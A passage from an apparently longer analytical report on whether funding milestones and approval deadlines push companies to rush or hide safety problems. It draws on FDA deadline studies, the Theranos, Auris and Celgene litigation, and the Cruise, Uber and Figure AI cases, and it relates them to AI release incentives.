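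FDA staff disputed the study in a published reply. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again reported that decisions pile up before deadlines and that safety problems are more common among the drugs approved then. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, challenged that analysis too. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's 2008 reply, so much of the published criticism comes from people connected with the agency, who also know its records well. The link between approval just before a deadline and later safety problems is best treated as contested.

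Even if drugs approved just before the deadline do have more safety problems later, the deadline may not be the cause. Reviewers can approve a straightforward drug early, while a drug with worrying side effects is likely to take them until the last week. Such drugs would have more safety problems later even if the FDA had no deadlines.

Calendar deadlines allow a cleaner comparison, since whether a review finishes in December or January is partly luck. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. In their data, December accounted for 18.64% of approvals across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, more than twice what an even spread would give. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported side effects,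 including hospital admissions and deaths, and the link was strongest for drugs whose reviews were most rushed.

*FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that researchers found the FDA's official target dates did not drive the increase in side effects. This finding doesn't confirm the earlier work on formal deadlines, and the researchers suspected self-imposed targets instead. An FDA spokesperson replied that almost 40% of approvals came in December from the 1980s until 1992, but that approvals had been more spread out since. Because the American data run from 1980 to 2016, some of the December effect may reflect the FDA's older practice.

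FDA reviewers have no financial stake in the drugs they review, so if the calendar results hold up, a deadline alone can make decisions worse. A funding tranche that expires on the same date would add a financial reason to hurry. The closest parallel in AI is an outside evaluator who has ten days to examine a model before a launch the company has already announced. The results are a weaker guide to how founders behave, because founders decide how much testing to do.

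### Whether a regulator absorbs the pressure

Drug companies can't respond to pressure by selling an untested drug, because the FDA has to approve it first. Trial data suggest that some of the pressure affects an earlier stage instead. Da Rin and colleagues found that bonuses were associated with weaker drugs in Phase 2, where the project team knows far more than anyone else about how promising a drug is. They found no clear harm in Phase 3, which costs around $310m per drug and is scrutinized by senior managers, or at the FDA's review, when the regulator also has the evidence.

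When companies are pressured to rush a drug through early development, the remaining trials still protect most people. Of the 31 drugs that cash-rich small companies hurried into Phase 2, only one reached Phase 3 within three years. If those companies could have sold their drugs straight after Phase 1, many of the other 30 might have reached the public. Instead, shareholders and the patients in the Phase 2 trials bore the consequences.

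Healio's *1 in 6 patients in phase 2 cancer trials receive therapies* (2025) reports that about one patient in six in these trials gets a treatment that regulators later approve, up from one in 80 in Phase 1. The researcher Jonathan Kimmelman told Healio that the improvement suggests a good filter, since companies should eliminate unsafe and ineffective drugs before they run large trials. When companies advance weak drugs to earn a bonus, they lower volunteers' odds of receiving a treatment that will be approved.

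A regulator therefore seems to protect the public from much of the danger while leaving some of the pressure in place. This is an inference, because no study compares similar drug companies with and without a regulator. The protection also depends on the rules having no large gaps. For example, the blood-testing company Theranos avoided most FDA review by running its tests in its own laboratories.

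In most places, AI models don't need a regulator's approval before release. Companies often launch them publicly right after internal testing, so a decision that would lead to a failed Phase 2 trial in biotech could put a weak AI product into general use. The biotech results may therefore understate the risk to the public from the same incentive in AI. But many flawed models do little harm, and a company can often correct or withdraw a hosted model within hours. Injuries caused by robots are closer to the drug case because withdrawing the product can't undo them.

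If governments did require approval, AI companies under pressure would probably take more risks before applying, for example by using a barely tested model internally or calling a wide release a preview. Patients in a drug trial have agreed to take part and have doctors monitoring them, but people outside an AI company haven't agreed to the risk that one of its internal agents will break into their systems. American drug rules address early risks by requiring companies to submit laboratory and animal data to the FDA before the first human trial. An approval rule for AI that applied only at launch would not cover the risks companies take before then.

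## Legal cases over milestones in biotech and medical devices

Lawsuits reveal what people wrote and said while deciding whether to hurry or wait. In the best-documented case, a judge found that Johnson & Johnson held up a surgical robot and saw the delay as a benefit, because it could then avoid the milestone payment due on the robot's approval. The evidence that milestones make companies rush is weaker. Theranos started testing patients' blood before its main device was ready, but its executives had begun misleading their retail partner three years earlier.

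These cases are a poor guide to how often milestones cause trouble. People sue when a product fails or a large payment doesn't arrive, so court records leave out companies that tested carefully and met their milestones. They also contain little about disputes that the parties settled early.

### Theranos and the Walgreens launch

Theranos hoped to run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger, using a desktop machine called the miniLab. In March 2018 the SEC (2018), the American securities regulator, accused its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and its president, Ramesh Balwani, of defrauding investors. The complaint against Balwani describes a contract with "Pharmacy A", apparently Walgreens, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). The companies signed it in July 2010, after Theranos promised to start testing in stores by the end of the year. In 2012 they split the launch into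 two phases. Theranos would first test samples in its own central laboratories, then put machines in the stores once it had regulatory approval.

The first phase was due to begin in September 2013. By that summer Theranos had not completed the scientific checks it needed to run even one patient test on the miniLab. According to the complaint, Holmes and Balwani decided to use an older machine that could perform only one type of test. In July they also told engineers to modify other manufacturers' machines, which normally needed blood from a vein, to work with finger-prick samples. The scientists had two months to prepare as many tests as they could.

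Theranos never used the miniLab for patients. At most, it ran 12 tests on the older machine and 50 to 60 on the modified machines. It ran the other hundred or more tests on standard equipment or sent them to outside laboratories.

This looks like a launch date cutting testing short, but the financial incentive is harder to establish. Walgreens had agreed to pay Theranos a $100m "innovation fee", and at the end of 2013 it agreed to pay part of it early so that Theranos could expand to more stores. Theranos then had about $30m left, enough for only a few months. The complaint doesn't give the original due dates or tie any of the fee to opening stores. Launching probably helped Theranos get the money sooner, but it might have been able to postpone the launch without losing any of the fee. The fee also came from a commercial partner, so it wasn't strictly a performance covenant, although the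 incentive could be much the same.

Much of the alleged fraud had causes other than the launch deadline. In 2010 Holmes and Balwani told Walgreens that the miniLab could perform about 90% of the tests that a large laboratory could. That claim helped win the contract, so the two executives partly created the deadline they later struggled to meet. In 2014, though no launch date required it, they gave investors forecasts of more than $100m in revenue for a year in which the company took in little more than $100,000.

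The deadline best explains a narrower decision, to use hastily modified machines from September 2013. Even then, an honest company could have asked for more time, since the launch had already been delayed by almost three years and Walgreens had rewritten the contract once.

Regulators later found that problems at Theranos's California laboratory put patients in "immediate jeopardy", and the company had to correct tens of thousands of test results, according to KQED. A woman testified at Holmes's criminal trial that a Theranos test had wrongly suggested she was having a miscarriage. In 2022 the jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. A second jury convicted Balwani of both. Neither verdict required proof of physical injury. There is good evidence that Theranos gave patients unreliable results, but nobody has established how many people this harmed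 or how many of the errors came from the rush to launch.

Theranos's contract with Walgreens scheduled the first phase to begin before the FDA approved the miniLab, so the company could meet the deadline and test patients without waiting for approval. By the time Walgreens ended the partnership, Theranos was testing blood from 40 stores. Walgreens sued for breach of contract in 2016 (Fortune, 2016).

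### The Auris earn-out

In 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a startup with two surgical robots. Monarch steers a flexible tube through the lungs to find and sample possible tumours. iPlatform, which was still in development, had six arms mounted beneath the operating table. J&J paid $3.4bn upfront and promised up to $2.35bn more through an earn-out tied to ten milestones.

| Milestone | Payment | Deadline |
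|---|---|---|
| FDA clears iPlatform for one upper and one lower abdominal operation | $400m | End of 2021 |
| FDA clears iPlatform for four groups of more complex operations | $150m each | End of 2023 |
| FDA clears either robot for removing growths from the digestive tract | $150m | End of 2023 |
| FDA clears Monarch for urinary-tract procedures | $100m | End of 2020 |
| FDA clears Monarch for destroying diseased soft tissue | $100m | End of 2022 |
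| Robot sales reach $575m in total | $500m | End of 2022 |
| Robot sales reach $1.65bn in total | $500m | End of 2024 |

Auris's owners were giving up control of the work that would decide whether they got paid, so they negotiated over how hard J&J had to try. Clauses that set the required effort come in two forms, according to the trial judgment in *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson* (Will, 2024). An outward-facing clause compares the buyer's effort with that of similar companies, while an inward-facing clause compares it with what the buyer usually does for its own products. Auris proposed an outward-facing clause, but J&J persuaded it to accept an inward-facing one by arguing that J&J's standards were higher than the industry's.

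The final contract required J&J to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to achieve each regulatory milestone, in line with its usual practice for a "priority medical device". J&J could consider ten factors, including safety, efficacy and profitability, but it could not base any decision on the cost of the earn-out.

### What the judge found about the delay

J&J was already developing its own robot, Verb, which was years behind schedule. Four days after the purchase closed, a J&J executive drafted a plan to compare Verb with iPlatform. Auris's staff feared that J&J would cancel the loser. Because iPlatform's first full prototype was only months old, they stopped most of their planned work and spent weeks on temporary fixes to get it through seven test operations. iPlatform won, but J&J then merged the two robots and the two teams, and within a year every engineer from Auris's iPlatform clinical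 engineering team had left.

J&J's chief executive, Alex Gorsky, asked why the robots were worth less combined than apart. The finance chief replied that the lower figure assumed J&J would pay every milestone in full. The head of medical devices then told Gorsky that the valuation improved "when you consider what will also happen with contingent payment", and Gorsky approved the next steps. In April 2020 J&J wrote down the expected cost of the iPlatform and sales milestones and recorded a $983.6m gain as a result. By the end of 2021 it had shelved iPlatform. The robots met none of the ten milestones, according to Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026).

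Will found that J&J had broken both its promise of effort and its promise to ignore the cost of the earn-out. She awarded Auris's former shareholders more than $1bn, including interest. The award took account of both sides' estimates and allowed for the chance that iPlatform would not have succeeded. Before the purchase, J&J had put the chance of meeting the first iPlatform milestone at 85% and the later ones at 75%.

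J&J also had motives other than avoiding the payment. It had capped its robotics budget at $500m to $600m a year, had spent heavily on Verb and wanted a robot that would sell more of its surgical instruments. The contract barred J&J from considering the cost of the earn-out at all, so Will did not have to decide whether J&J would have kept the robots separate without the earn-out. The emails are strong evidence that the payment influenced the decision, but weaker evidence that J&J would have decided differently without it.

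### A patient's death and the incentive to hide it

The most serious safety event in the case involved a J&J catheter that destroys tissue with microwaves. Monarch needed the catheter to meet its $100m soft-tissue milestone. In December 2018, a patient in a ten-person lung study died some weeks after being treated with the catheter, and the FDA began investigating whether J&J's subsidiary should have obtained permission before starting the study.

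J&J briefed its negotiators on the death on January 14, 2019. Ten days later, Gorsky told Auris's founder, Frederic Moll, that J&J was so certain of the milestone that it regarded the $100m as effectively an upfront payment. Moll learned of the death only after the purchase closed in April. Will held that J&J had committed fraud by concealing the death. She did not find that the catheter had caused it.

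A milestone can therefore give a company a reason to hide a safety problem without giving it a reason to hurry. If Auris had known about the death, it would have demanded cash instead of the $100m promise. An AI company that buys a startup might likewise conceal a serious incident in its own systems if the startup's milestones depended on those systems.

The FDA then required a new clinical study, which made the deadline impossible to meet. Auris's former shareholders argued that J&J should have started that study promptly instead of first trying to persuade the agency that it had not needed permission. Will rejected this claim because the delay after the death was outside J&J's control and the contract allowed J&J to consider the FDA's views. The same clause penalised J&J for a delay it had imposed for its own reasons, but not for this one, which followed a safety problem.

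### Whether Auris was in too much of a hurry

Auris's staff and J&J had opposite incentives. Moll wanted to seek approval for simple operations first, with the smallest clinical programme the FDA would accept. J&J preferred to start with gastric bypass, a harder operation that uses more of J&J's instruments. J&J's head of device research wrote that "we cannot do the wrong things" for the sake of a timeline, and worried that the milestone rewards might encourage bad behaviour.

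Will sided with Auris. Witnesses for both sides agreed that device makers normally begin with a basic version, and she found that safety considerations favoured doing so. J&J had done this with its own orthopaedic robot, and the team behind it earned cash bonuses for rapid FDA clearance. On this evidence, the milestone encouraged Auris to seek clearance for a narrower use, which the FDA would still review. A robotics startup might also start small if it could meet a launch milestone by placing robots in one fenced-off warehouse. It could not meet the milestone this way if only a general launch counted.

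J&J later blamed the missed milestones on technical faults. The robot's arms became hot to the touch, its software was sometimes unstable, and staff could not have moved a very large patient off the table if the power had failed. Will agreed that the faults existed but considered them solvable. She also noted that J&J began collecting evidence of design flaws only after the shareholders sued. Like Krafton when it complained of a "premature release", J&J owed the money and so had a financial reason to call the product unready. The court heard 32 witnesses in a ten-day trial to decide whether to believe J&J's explanation.

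### The appeal and the change in FDA rules

In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the judgment, including the fraud finding, but reversed Will's ruling on the first iPlatform milestone. The contract tied that milestone payment to the FDA's 510(k) process, which clears a device because it is similar to one already on sale. In August 2019 the FDA told J&J that it would no longer accept new surgical robots through this process and that they would need "De Novo" review, which is meant for devices with no close equivalent. J&J had estimated that De Novo review would add about two months for Verb.

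Will had ruled that J&J had an implied duty to seek approval through the new process. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026), because the parties could have foreseen such a change and the contract had left that risk with Auris's shareholders. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein attribute about $300m of the original award to this milestone in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*. The shareholders' law firm, Selendy Gay (2026), puts the final judgment at about $811m.

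The reversal matters for any AI contract that ties money to a named safety test. If the evaluator replaces the test with a stricter one, a company that passes the new version might still lose its payment. That risk would give the company a reason to finish before the test changed. The parties could avoid this by agreeing in advance that a successor test counts and that the deadline moves with it.

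### Celgene and the drug that was 36 days late

Bristol Myers Squibb bought the drug company Celgene for $80.3bn in 2019. As part of the price, Celgene's shareholders received contingent value rights, tradable promises of a further $9 a share if the FDA approved three drugs on time. Two of the drugs, including the lymphoma treatment liso-cel, had to be approved by December 31, 2020, and the third by March 31, 2021, according to Claims Journal's *Bristol Myers Beats $6.4 Billion Lawsuit Over Delayed Cancer Drug* (2024). The other two drugs met their deadlines, but the FDA approved liso-cel on February 5, 2021, 36 days late, so the rights lapsed and Bristol Myers paid nothing on them.

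The delay saved the company about $6.4bn, or $178m for each of the 36 days. No new cancer drug earns close to that in a day, so from December 2020 Bristol Myers stood to gain far more from a short delay than from prompt sales. The savings are evidence of an incentive to delay, but they would have been the same if the company had done everything it could to avoid one.

UMB Bank, the trustee for the holders of the rights, alleges that the delay was deliberate. According to BioPharma Dive, its two main complaints are that Bristol Myers left necessary information out of its first application and failed to prepare two manufacturing plants for inspection. BioSpace's *Celgene Shareholders Hit BMS with Fresh Lawsuit for Allegedly Dodging CVR Payments* quotes the complaint as saying that the contract required "Diligent Efforts" to win approval. The pandemic is another possible explanation for the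 delay, since Bristol Myers announced in November 2020 that travel restrictions had kept the FDA from inspecting a plant in Texas.

Almost five years after the approval, no court had decided whether Bristol Myers slowed the drug on purpose. Federal judge Jesse Furman let the case proceed in June 2022, as Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers Must Face $6.4 Billion Suit Over Celgene CVRs* (2022) reported, but dismissed it in September 2024 because UMB had not been properly appointed as trustee. UMB corrected this and sued again that November for $6.7bn, according to Claims Journal's *Bristol Myers Faces Renewed, $6.7B Lawsuit Over Delayed Cancer Drug* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers to Face $6.7 Billion Celgene Deal Payout Suit* (2025) reports that Furman allowed the new suit to go ahead in December 2025.

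### Who controls the work and who gets the money

Theranos did the work and received the money, so it had a reason to launch. J&J and Bristol Myers controlled the work and owed the money, so they, like Krafton, gained if a product missed its deadline. A Chinese founder with a valuation adjustment mechanism (VAM) also controls the work and may owe money, but only for missing the target, so the founder has the same reason to hurry as one waiting for a tranche.

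If conditional funding affects AI companies' release dates at all, most of it should therefore reward speed, because a startup usually controls its own product. Takeovers are the main exception. A large developer that buys a robotics startup and owes its founders $200m if the product launches by December could save the money by launching in January. Investors such as Amazon can sometimes influence a milestone too, but they receive shares for their money, whereas a buyer already owns the company when it pays an earn-out.

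This kind of delay does little for safety. J&J's contest between the two robots left iPlatform with temporary fixes, and the merger drove out people who knew how to repair them. If UMB's allegations are true, Bristol Myers put off safety work by being slow to prepare its plants for inspection, and patients with late-stage lymphoma waited longer for a treatment.

A buyer's promise of effort protects the sellers still waiting to be paid, but it can also put pressure on a buyer that has good reasons to wait. The Auris contract addressed this by including safety among the factors J&J could consider, and J&J could show the court the FDA's letters to justify the delay with its catheter. A company that postponed an AI model to test it might have only its own engineers' reports to show. Former shareholders who had lost $200m would probably call those reports a pretext, and after the Auris case a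 judge might take that accusation seriously. A written request for more testing from an outside evaluator, made before the deadline passed, would be much harder to dismiss.

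## Case reports from self-driving cars and humanoid robots

The self-driving car company Cruise is the clearest known case of an investor making a payment depend on deployment itself. Cruise took almost four years to meet the condition, and the payment was no longer at stake when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 while the company was working towards its own launch date. A former safety head at the robot maker Figure AI alleges that executives cut a safety plan after investors had seen it and put in their money. There is no good evidence in any of the three cases that an investor's terms made the company hurry.

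These cases, like the lawsuits over drugs and medical devices, attracted attention because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often milestones lead to harm.

### SoftBank's conditional $1.35bn

General Motors (GM) bought Cruise in 2016 and ran it as a separate unit. In May 2018 the SoftBank Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25bn in it. According to GM (2018), the fund would pay $900m at closing and the other $1.35bn, three fifths of the total, once Cruise's cars were "ready for commercial deployment". GM put in another $1.1bn and expected the investments to carry Cruise to "commercialization at scale beginning in 2019".

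SoftBank's other terms allowed a fairly long wait for returns. Korosec (2018) reported in *SoftBank Will Invest $2.25 Billion in GM's Self-Driving Car Unit Cruise* that neither side could try to cash out for seven years. SoftBank's Michael Ronen thought that would give the technology time to get close to maturity, and he named both Cruise's speed and its approach to safety as reasons for the deal. After the seven years, SoftBank could exchange its shares for GM's at a rate based on Cruise's value at the time, according to GM's annual report for 2021.

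The published summaries give no deadline for Cruise to deploy its cars. If the contract had none either, a month's delay would only have postponed the $1.35bn payment by a month. At a cost of capital of 10% a year, that would have cost about $11m. Cruise lost about $1.2bn before interest and taxes in 2021, or $100m a month, so its running costs were probably a much stronger reason to want paying customers soon.

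Cruise did not launch at scale in 2019. Demaitre (2022), in *Cruise to Get $1.35B More From SoftBank to Commercialize Autonomous Vehicles*, attributes the delay to safety and regulatory concerns. Cruise still raised $1.2bn in 2019 and $2.7bn in 2021 from GM and outside investors including Microsoft and Walmart, without meeting SoftBank's condition.

### What counted as deployment

In November 2021 Cruise's staff began taking rides through San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. They had completed more than 600 trips by February 1, 2022, when Cruise invited the public to sign up for free rides. Interim chief executive Kyle Vogt announced the same day that Cruise had met SoftBank's milestone. In GM's *2021 Full-Year and Q4 Letter to Shareholders* (2022), chief executive Mary Barra wrote that SoftBank would now invest the $1.35bn "as planned".

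Regulators had not yet allowed Cruise to charge for these rides (MarketBeat, 2022), so it is unclear whether they counted as commercial deployment. The law firm Weil, which advised SoftBank, says the money was due when Cruise achieved commercial deployment, but GM's original announcement required only that the cars be ready for it. According to Vogt, SoftBank had agreed to pay "when we started operating fully driverless cars", which doesn't require customers. GM also made the payment "subject to regulatory approval", without explaining whether that meant approval of the cars or of the investment.

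The contract presumably defines the trigger more precisely than any of these summaries. If its definition resembled Vogt's version, Cruise could meet it with a small free service. Under a strict reading, Cruise would have had to wait another four months for permission to charge.

A loose definition may be no worse for safety, because it lets a company collect the money while its fleet is small and easy to watch, much as Auris hoped to start with simple operations. A milestone of 1,000 paying customers a day would be harder to meet with a token launch, but it would also reward the company for expanding quickly.

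### GM buys out SoftBank

SoftBank seems never to have paid the $1.35bn. On March 18, 2022, GM (2022) announced that it was buying SoftBank's stake in Cruise for $2.1bn and would invest the $1.35bn itself. *GM shuts the door on a Cruise IPO* (Hetzner, 2022) reports that SoftBank kept no shares or rights in Cruise. GM's ownership rose to about 80%.

The buyout price suggests that the $1.35bn tranche had become a poor deal for Cruise's other owners. In 2018 GM said that the full $2.25bn would buy 19.6% of Cruise, which implies that SoftBank would get both sets of shares at the 2018 price. SoftBank had paid $900m for the first set and sold it for 2.3 times as much. If the second set had risen by the same proportion, Cruise would have had to give SoftBank about $3.2bn of shares for $1.35bn.

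Part of the $2.1bn may have been compensation to SoftBank for giving up that bargain. If GM compensated it in full, the rise in the share price, *m*, would satisfy

$900m × *m* + $1.35bn × (*m* − 1) = $2.1bn

which gives *m* = 1.53. The second set of shares would then have been worth about $2.1bn, still far more than SoftBank had agreed to pay. Both figures are rough, because SoftBank's shares carried special rights that ordinary shares lacked.

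As with Amazon's commitment to OpenAI, a promise to buy shares at a fixed price matters most to a company whose value has fallen. Cruise's value had risen, so it could probably have raised the $1.35bn on better terms from another investor. Its managers may still have wanted to meet the milestone for the publicity, or because the cash was already promised.

### The letter to California regulators

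On May 19, 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) received an anonymous letter from someone who claimed to work for Cruise. The commission was due to vote two weeks later on whether Cruise could charge for driverless rides. The writer said that employees generally did not think Cruise was ready to launch to the public, but that "there is fear of admitting this because of expectations from leadership and investors", as InsideEVs quotes it. According to The Drive's *Tipster Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems*, the writer called this a subjective opinion.

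Creative Collaboration's *Cruise accused of ‘chaotic’ safety culture by alleged whisleblower* (2022), a repost of an Automotive News report, describes three of the letter's more specific complaints. According to the letter, cars regularly got stuck, alone or in groups, and staff sometimes had to tow them away. The letter also accused Cruise of leaving one documented safety concern unaddressed for six months and of hiding crash information from employees who worked on critical safety systems. The first complaint is easy to believe, because several Cruise cars blocked an intersection in late June until staff removed them.

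Cruise replied that several government agencies tracked and published its safety record. It also cited an April 2022 internal survey of more than 2,000 employees, in which 94% of respondents agreed that "Safety is a top priority here".

The survey and the letter are both weak evidence. An employee could think that safety was a priority and still doubt that the cars were ready, and anyone afraid to admit such doubts might have hidden them from an employer's survey too. Smart Cities Dive reports that The Wall Street Journal saw a copy of the letter but could not verify that the writer worked for Cruise. The writer may also have misjudged what colleagues thought.

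Even if the writer was right, the "investors" were probably GM, Microsoft, Walmart and the other remaining shareholders, none of whom is known to have made funding conditional on a launch. SoftBank is very unlikely to have been one of them, because Cruise had announced the milestone in February and SoftBank had sold its stake in March.

CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) approved the paid service on June 2. This was the first time California had let a company charge for driverless rides, according to *GM's Cruise can now charge for robotaxi rides in San Francisco* (Liedtke, 2022). The commission later said it was looking into the letter, but did not say whether the commissioners had known about it when they voted.

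### The 2023 accident

On October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet before it stopped. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless licence. According to Luu, the department said that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging and that another agency had told the department about it. Cruise's staff admitted that they hadn't explained the dragging to regulators, but said they had played the full video.

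Cruise said in an early statement, now in the CPUC's files, that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators. Fortune (2023) reported that the commission alleged a cover-up and threatened a fine of around $1.5m. Cruise later conceded, in a statement quoted by Teslarati, that its response "fell well short of expectations". According to Fortune (2024), GM had previously left Cruise largely alone but was closely involved in its daily work by May 2024. Cruise eventually paid state and federal penalties, and in December 2024 GM announced it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

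If Cruise did try to hide the dragging, the risk of losing the licence its whole business depended on was reason enough, even without an investor milestone.

| Date | What happened at Cruise | Status of the $1.35bn |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | SoftBank agrees to invest | Depends on deployment |
| 2019 | Cruise postpones its launch | Depends on deployment |
| November 2021 | Staff start taking driverless rides | Depends on deployment |
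| February 2022 | The public can sign up for free rides | Cruise announces that it has met the condition |
| March 2022 | GM buys SoftBank's stake | GM takes over the commitment |
| June 2022 | California allows paid rides | No known condition remains |
| October 2023 | A Cruise car drags a pedestrian | No known condition remains |

### Whether the tranche made Cruise hurry

The accident happened 20 months after Cruise announced the milestone. The tranche could have contributed only if it had affected Cruise's work by early 2022 in a way that still made the cars more dangerous in October 2023. For example, Cruise might have put off difficult engineering work to start driverless rides sooner and never returned to it. No published evidence suggests that anything like this happened, and Cruise had plenty of time to fix such a shortcut.

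The tranche is more likely to have affected when Cruise opened its cars to the public. Cruise opened a public waiting list only three months after the first staff ride. Messages from that winter might show whether anyone mentioned SoftBank's money when choosing the date, but none have come to light. At Johnson & Johnson, emails about Auris provided this kind of evidence.

Cruise postponed its 2019 launch with $1.35bn at stake, reportedly in part over safety. This is weak evidence that it resisted the pressure, because a covenant has little influence on a company that is far from its target. If the cars could not yet drive without a human in 2019, skipping a few weeks of tests would not have earned the money, and Cruise gave up little by waiting. Its behaviour in late 2021, when the cars were nearly ready, would be a better test.

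Regulators also limited what Cruise could gain by hurrying. In November 2021 it applied for permission to charge for rides, and it waited about seven months for an answer. According to a CPUC presentation (2022), the permit covered only 30 cars on selected streets, between 10pm and 6am, at up to 30 miles an hour and never in heavy rain or fog. Most AI software companies face no such limits, so a similar tranche could have a larger effect on them.

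Other pressures fit the dates better. In February 2022, GM told its shareholders that Cruise was on track for $50bn in annual revenue by the end of the decade. Cruise's revenue in 2021 was $106m, none of it from paid driverless rides, so revenue would have had to double roughly every year for nine years. No investor would have taken Cruise's shares if it missed that target. But GM was still committed to the target after SoftBank's tranche was no longer available, and Cruise could only get near it by putting far more cars on the road.

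Cruise's employees also had a financial interest in progress. After the 2016 takeover, GM gave some of them share awards that depended on "technology and commercialization milestones". At the end of 2021, employees also held 66.2m share units that would vest only if Cruise went public or changed owners. Taipei Times (2022) reports that Dan Ammann, Cruise's previous chief executive, had pushed for a listing and that GM fired him in December 2021. The reported dispute was over strategy and independence, not over how quickly to launch. In March 2022 Cruise ruled out a listing for the time being and set up a programme to give employees some flexibility to sell shares.

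### Uber's fatal test crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, two months before SoftBank signed its deal with Cruise, a modified Uber Volvo that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over if something went wrong.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time the software changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's designers had not allowed for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

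The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash but, as designed, held off braking for one second. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this pause because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to act in the meantime, but the system gave no alert when the pause began. While the car was moving, she had spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic braking while its system was driving.

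NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* identifies the operator's distraction as the probable cause. In it, the board also blames Uber for inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures to keep them alert, and attributes all three to an "inadequate safety culture". The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said Uber "did not make safety the top priority", according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*. The board also found that Arizona had not supervised the tests closely enough.

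### Deadlines inside Uber

A weak safety culture can have many causes. The NTSB's summary doesn't mention deadlines, but press reports do. Uber had planned to start a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018, according to Fortune (2018). Autofile (2018) describes "mounting pressure" to meet that goal and to impress senior executives. Both articles relied on reporting by the New York Times.

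Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in August 2017, had considered closing the self-driving unit. He was due to take a test ride in April 2018, and employees were anxious for it to go well, according to Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*. Uber's cars were struggling to meet the company's goal of 13 miles between operator interventions. Waymo reported more than 5,500 miles per intervention in California in 2017 and GM about 1,200, though the companies were driving on different roads.

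Around October 2017, Uber began to move from two employees in each car to one. Some employees warned managers that a lone operator might find it harder to stay alert. Uber said it had made the change slowly, and that the second person had been there to record feedback, not to keep the car safe. Even so, a second employee taking notes might have noticed that the driver was looking at her phone. Uber was also testing much faster. Its cars took until September 2017 to cover their first million miles, and drove another two million in the six months before the crash.

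*Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) reports that an email leaked to The Information shows senior managers were warned about frequent accidents before Herzberg's death. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving cars in self-driving mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's, so the total makes the cars look worse than they were, although a car that brakes unexpectedly can cause others to hit it.

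Neither the NTSB's summary nor these press reports mention an investor's milestone. That doesn't rule one out, because Uber was still private and most of its investors' contracts were not public. The reported pressure came from inside the company, but it worked much like a tranche. The self-driving unit depended on money from an executive who had recently considered closing it, and the April ride was an informal milestone. Cornelli and Yosha's theory of window dressing would apply about as well to Uber's engineers as to a founder preparing a demonstration for investors.

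Uber reportedly reduced the number of people watching its cars to meet a launch date it had set for itself. A founder with no investor milestones could create the same pressure with an ambitious plan and a nervous team. This makes it harder to blame a covenant when a company that has one cuts corners.

Uber's crash also happened during testing, long before any launch. Arizona regulated self-driving cars so lightly that Uber could test unfinished software on public roads without first explaining how it would keep operators alert. The NTSB recommended that the state require such a plan from any company applying to test there. If the quickest way to meet a funding milestone based on test results were to drive more miles with fewer staff, the milestone could increase this kind of risk without bringing the release date forward.

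### The Figure AI lawsuit

Figure AI builds humanoid robots for factories, warehouses and homes. In September 2025 it raised more than $1bn at a valuation of $39bn, 15 times its valuation in early 2024. The same month, it fired Robert Gruendel, its head of product safety. Gruendel sued in federal court in California on November 21.

According to Newsio (2025), Gruendel's lawyers say that Figure dismissed him days after he made his "most direct and documented safety complaints". He says he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He alleges that one robot malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure rejected several of his proposals to reduce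 risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

Gruendel says in his complaint that he presented a safety plan to two potential investors and later advised Figure's leaders not to cut it back, according to VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired*. He alleges that they gutted the plan soon after the funding round closed, and that this could look like fraud on the investors.

A Figure spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were false, KM Journal reports. Gruendel says the reason Figure gave him was a vague change in business direction. He seeks damages and a jury trial. As of early December 2026, more than a year after he sued, no court had tested his claims at trial, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

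Gruendel, a dismissed employee suing for damages, has a reason to describe events in the worst light, and Figure has an equally strong reason to deny his account. Documents could settle part of the dispute fairly easily. If the plan investors saw differs sharply from the one Figure followed a month later, the company would have to explain why. Proving that Figure dismissed Gruendel for objecting would be harder.

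### When investors ask for a safety plan

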